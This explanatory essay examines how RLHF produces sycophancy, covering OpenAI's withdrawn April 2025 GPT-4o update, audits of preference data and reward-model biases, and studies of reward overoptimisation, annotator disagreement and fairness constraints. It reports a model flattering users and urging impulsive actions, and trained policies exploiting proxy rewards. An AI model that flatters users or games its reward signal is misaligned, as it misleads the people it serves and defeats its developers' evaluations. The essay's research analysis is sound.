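Deployment tests a model in new settings, even if nobody planned the test. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too eager to please, which researchers call *sycophancy*. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

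### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains these models first on example answers and then by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

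Before launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone than about sycophancy, which none of the launch evaluations measured. OpenAI sided with the users and launched the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The release finished on a Friday. By Sunday night the company was changing the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

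This is good evidence that user approval and expert judgement can diverge, but weaker evidence about the cause. Several things changed at once, and OpenAI reports no experiment that removed them one at a time. It calls its explanation an early assessment. A thumbs-up is also not a preference comparison, because the user rates one answer without seeing an alternative.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. People know at once whether an answer is pleasant, but they may take months to find out whether it was right to encourage them to quit their job. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its launch process and says behavioural problems can now block a release even when user tests look good.

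### What preference data reward

A common explanation for sycophancy is that people prefer answers that agree with them, and that models learn this from preference data. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested it on three public datasets. They had a language model grade how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In a check on 299 answers, the grader matched the majority of three human labellers 92% of the time. The figures below are the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus the share in which it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

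| Dataset | Who judged | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it comes from cases where the user was right. The last column is the worrying one. Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favoured answers that endorsed mistaken moral claims, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred answers that didn't. The datasets differ in their prompts as well as their judges, so the contrast doesn't show that choosing different annotators would be enough to avoid the problem.

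Even a slight preference for agreement in the comparisons can have a large effect after training. In HH-RLHF the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%. Suppose a reward model turns this into a fixed bonus for agreeing, equal to log(35.5/24.9) or about 0.35, and the reference model agrees with users half the time. The formula for the best RLHF policy multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp(0.35/α). With α = 0.1, the trained model would agree 97% of the time. Community Alignment's much smaller imbalance, 15.8% against 14.3%, would still raise the rate to 73%. Real reward models also respond to other qualities, which may outweigh the bonus. But a reward model that can't distinguish valid claims from invalid ones will apply the bonus to agreement with both. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises a similar formal analysis,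 in which the direction of drift depends on whether agreeable answers tend to get higher reward among those the model already gives.

Reward models add errors of their own. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, such as length or jargon, and compared reward models' choices with the majority vote of three people. The models disagreed with people on 39.4% of pairs overall, and on more than half the pairs for jargon and for vagueness. They agreed with people most often on lists, which people also liked. Three commercial language models acting as judges chose the flattering answer 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. This matters because developers often use such judges in place of people.

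The training data may be part of the cause. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one of the two answers contained a list, people picked that answer 65.5% of the time. A reward model can learn to favor lists rather than the qualities that made those answers good. When training included additional pairs in which the padded or flattering answer loses, disagreement with people fell only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

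Correcting a reward model's reliance on one feature can also increase its reliance on another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that a reward model prevented from rewarding length is likely to rely more on sycophancy or on how confident an answer sounds. Neither of the two audits measured confidence separately, so there is less evidence about it.

Some sycophancy arises after training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. OpenAI had also seen ChatGPT's memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory does so in general.

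### How far a reward model can be trusted

The audits test reward models on fixed sets of answers, but training searches for answers with high scores, and the general theory of proxies predicts that this search will find the reward model's mistakes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quickly this happens. Human judgements were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimised answers against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

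They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n sampling*, which generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, the gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n: d·(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d·(a − b·log d)

Here a reflects how fast the answers improve at first, and b reflects how fast the proxy's errors offset that improvement. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.1, the best-of-n gain peaks at 0.9 when d is 3 and falls to zero when d is 6. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted results for n up to 60,000.

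Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the peak gold score, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from the initial model, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. Methods such as DPO, which don't use a separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

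Collecting more comparisons helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model the improvement in true reward is at most

σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL divergence allowed, σ is the spread of true rewards among answers, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. If p is one half, going from ten thousand comparisons to a hundred million raises the data limit by only 41%. The formula also suggests how far to optimise. K should grow with the logarithm of M, since a smaller K wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

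Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With error-free labels, a curve of this shape explained at least 97% of the variation in the best gold score, though a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. The theory assumes that the rewards of different answers are independent, so a comparison gives no information about answers outside it. Marklund and colleagues' bound on proxies relied on a similar assumption. The experiments also only selected or reweighted answers from an existing model and didn't train a new one.

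Collecting fresh comparisons during training also helps. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) ran four rounds, collecting new comparisons of the latest model's answers in each. After one round, gold scores turned negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds they stayed positive, even when the reward model was trained only on the newest comparisons, so the improvement didn't come just from having more data. Keeping all the earlier comparisons worked better still. Some overoptimisation remained, and a model that had already overoptimised was hard to recover, so restarting each round from the supervised fine-tuned model was safest. Apart from the gold model, the models in this study were very small, with at most 410 million parameters.

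A more accurate judge doesn't always train a better model. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) trained language models to judge pairs of short stories, with a 32-billion-parameter gold judge as the reference. Judges that reasoned first agreed with the gold judge more often than judges that answered immediately. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, the models trained by the immediate judges reached higher peak performance. In a separate test, a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better writer than a later version of the same judge with 82.3% accuracy.

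The winning stories weren't obviously better by human standards. In one setting, 94% of the stories sampled from the model trained by an immediate judge opened with the same line. Raychev and colleagues also had another model choose between the two kinds of story. It picked those from the immediate judges' models in 42 of 80 cases, which is no clear preference. The gold judge was an immediate judge too, and may have been biased towards judges like itself.

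All these gold standards are models, so the experiments measure how one learned reward departs from another. They show that a reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor predictor of how much a policy can be optimised against it before the gold-standard score falls. The experiments don't measure how soon human experts would notice the decline.

### When annotators disagree

A gold model also judges every comparison by the same standard, whereas annotators often want different things. Suppose half of them prefer short answers to medium ones and medium ones to long ones, and the other half have the opposite order. If nobody makes mistakes, every pair of lengths splits the votes evenly. A Bradley-Terry reward model will then give all three lengths the same score, although every annotator has a definite preference. If the first group makes up 60% of annotators, the model will rank the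 lengths as that group does and treat the other 40% of votes as mistakes. It will also give the three lengths similar scores, which understates how much length matters to both groups.

Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, keep such groups apart without knowing who belongs to which. Their method, POPL, starts with many candidate reward functions and treats each comparison as a test that a candidate passes or fails:

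1. Put the comparisons in random order.
2. Discard the candidates that fail the first comparison, then those that fail the second, and so on. If all the remaining candidates fail a comparison, skip it.
3. Keep the survivor, reshuffle, and repeat until there is a full new set of candidates.
4. Change these slightly at random and start again.

The comparisons that come first matter most, so different shuffles favour candidates that suit different groups. A few comparisons from a new user are then enough to choose a reward for that person. In a grid world where half the simulated annotators wanted a robot to use the top door and half the bottom one, POPL found a good policy for each group, while many runs of a standard method found a policy for only one group.

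The language-model test used comparisons that people had made for either helpfulness or harmlessness, without labels showing which. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, an ordinary reward model failed 25.1% of the time and POPL failed 17.6% of the time, but POPL was less accurate on helpfulness (66.1% against 68.2%). When both methods scored answers cautiously, a rival method failed less often than POPL (13.4% against 15.0%). The "groups" in this test were two instructions to annotators rather than two populations, so the test provides little evidence about real social disagreement.

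Separating the groups also leaves open whose preferences should count. If the system picks a reward from a user's own comparisons, someone who enjoys flattery will get a reward that favours it.

### A fairness constraint on the reward model

Some disagreements follow demographic lines, and a reward model may match one group's preferences better than another's. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, published in February 2026, limits this during training. For each comparison, the reward model assigns a probability to the choice that the person made. The method constrains the average of this probability in one of three ways:

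- *Demographic parity*: the average must be nearly equal for every group.
- *Equalised odds*: the averages must be nearly equal among the comparisons that the model ranks correctly, and also among those it ranks wrongly.
- *Counterfactual fairness*: the averages must be nearly equal among people who share an attribute that may legitimately matter, such as age.

During training, the algorithm adds a penalty for breaking the chosen constraint and increases the penalty until the model meets the constraint. It compares each group with one reference group instead of with every other group, so ten groups need nine comparisons instead of 45.

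Demographic parity here, unlike the lender's version, requires the reward model to agree equally well with each group's choices. If annotators in every group preferred answers containing the same stereotype, a reward model could favour the stereotype and still satisfy the constraint.

The main test used BBQ, a set of questions about social groups. In the ambiguous questions, the text doesn't contain the answer, so a model should say that it can't tell. These are the bias scores, where lower is better:

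| Model | Original | Demographic parity | Equalised odds | Counterfactual fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 14.73 | 6.81 | 12.96 | 10.55 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 11.91 | 9.15 | 10.86 | 9.01 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 11.44 | 9.11 | 10.87 | 8.04 |

Bias fell in every case, and accuracy ranged from 1.3 points lower to 4.4 points higher. The baseline was the original language model, not a reward model trained on the same comparisons without a constraint, so some of the improvement may come from the comparisons themselves. The reward model also chose the answers directly, so the test didn't measure what would happen if it were used to train the language model further. The paper does prove that such training would leave the language model at most slightly less fair than training with an ordinary reward would, but this doesn't guarantee that the model would be fair.

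Someone still has to choose the fairness definition, the groups to compare and the size of gap to allow. The best definition varied even for the same model: demographic parity worked best for Gemma on BBQ, but equalised odds worked best when reward models picked the least toxic of ten answers. Fairness metric elicitation could help by asking people to compare the results of different definitions. Inferring the constraint from examples, as Galhotra and colleagues did for clustering, would require an expert to show what fair treatment looks like across many answers, because a difference between groups can't be seen in a single answer.

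### What copying an expert leaves out

Demonstrations can also misrepresent what an expert wants, because a model can learn how experts write without learning what they know. Suppose a doctor writes example answers that each state a dose, and she never writes "I would have to check", because she always knows. For a drug the model has learned little about, it might give the correct dose a probability of 30%, for a loss of 1.20. If it answered "I would have to check" half the time, that probability would fall to 15% and the loss would rise to 1.90. Supervised fine-tuning therefore teaches the model to state a dose confidently even when the dose is probably wrong, though the doctor would never have guessed. Bou and colleagues' trained model had the same fault when it invented preliminary findings for grant abstracts.

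Comparisons can correct this if the judge knows the right dose. A judge who doesn't may prefer the confident answer, and then the comparisons make the problem worse.

Copying also passes on the demonstrators' biases, but it doesn't magnify them as optimisation can. If experts agree with a user's mistaken claims 59% of the time, a perfect copy will too. In the earlier calculation, optimising for a preference of the same strength led to agreement 97% of the time. The demonstrators may also be models. OpenAI describes its example answers as written by "humans or existing models", so a new model could inherit habits that an older one acquired from preference training.

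Later training may not remove biases that a model learned from demonstrations. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* points out that a strong penalty for diverging from the reference model preserves that model's biases along with its abilities. The same penalty is a standard defence against overoptimisation, so a developer who distrusts both the reward model and the demonstrations can't set it to protect against both.

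Gaps in coverage are harder to notice because nothing in the data looks wrong. If an expert's unwritten limit matters for one question in a thousand, 500 randomly chosen demonstrations have a 61% chance of including no example of it. Comparisons on the same questions would miss it just as often. What people ask can also change after the experts have finished writing. OpenAI learned from the GPT-4o episode that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year before and hadn't been a main concern.

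### Written principles

Developers can also write down what they intend. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Within limits that OpenAI sets, the new version treats a person's instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what that person values. OpenAI also dropped much of the earlier advice on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgement for cases that instructions don't cover.

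The word "ordinarily" matters because instructions, like the proxy rewards in inverse reward design, are most reliable in the situations their writers had in mind. Shaikh and colleagues' study of personal emails suggested that instructions can also be less informative than examples.

A clear principle can still have little effect on a model's behaviour. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the GPT-4o update. OpenAI could therefore call the update's sycophancy a failure by its own written standard, but none of its launch tests checked whether the model followed that standard.

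Turning principles into a reward creates another proxy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched a list of 3,602 values for 20 that were likely to make an automated judge favour sycophantic answers. The candidates included supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They then trained a small language model using grading instructions that either emphasised or played down these values. Emphasising them raised inappropriate agreement by only about 3 percentage points, even though they had been picked to produce this effect, and values chosen at random moved agreement in both directions. Still, few people who ask a model to be supportive want it to endorse their mistakes. A developer who grades answers against written principles therefore needs to test the grader on conversations in which users are confidently wrong.
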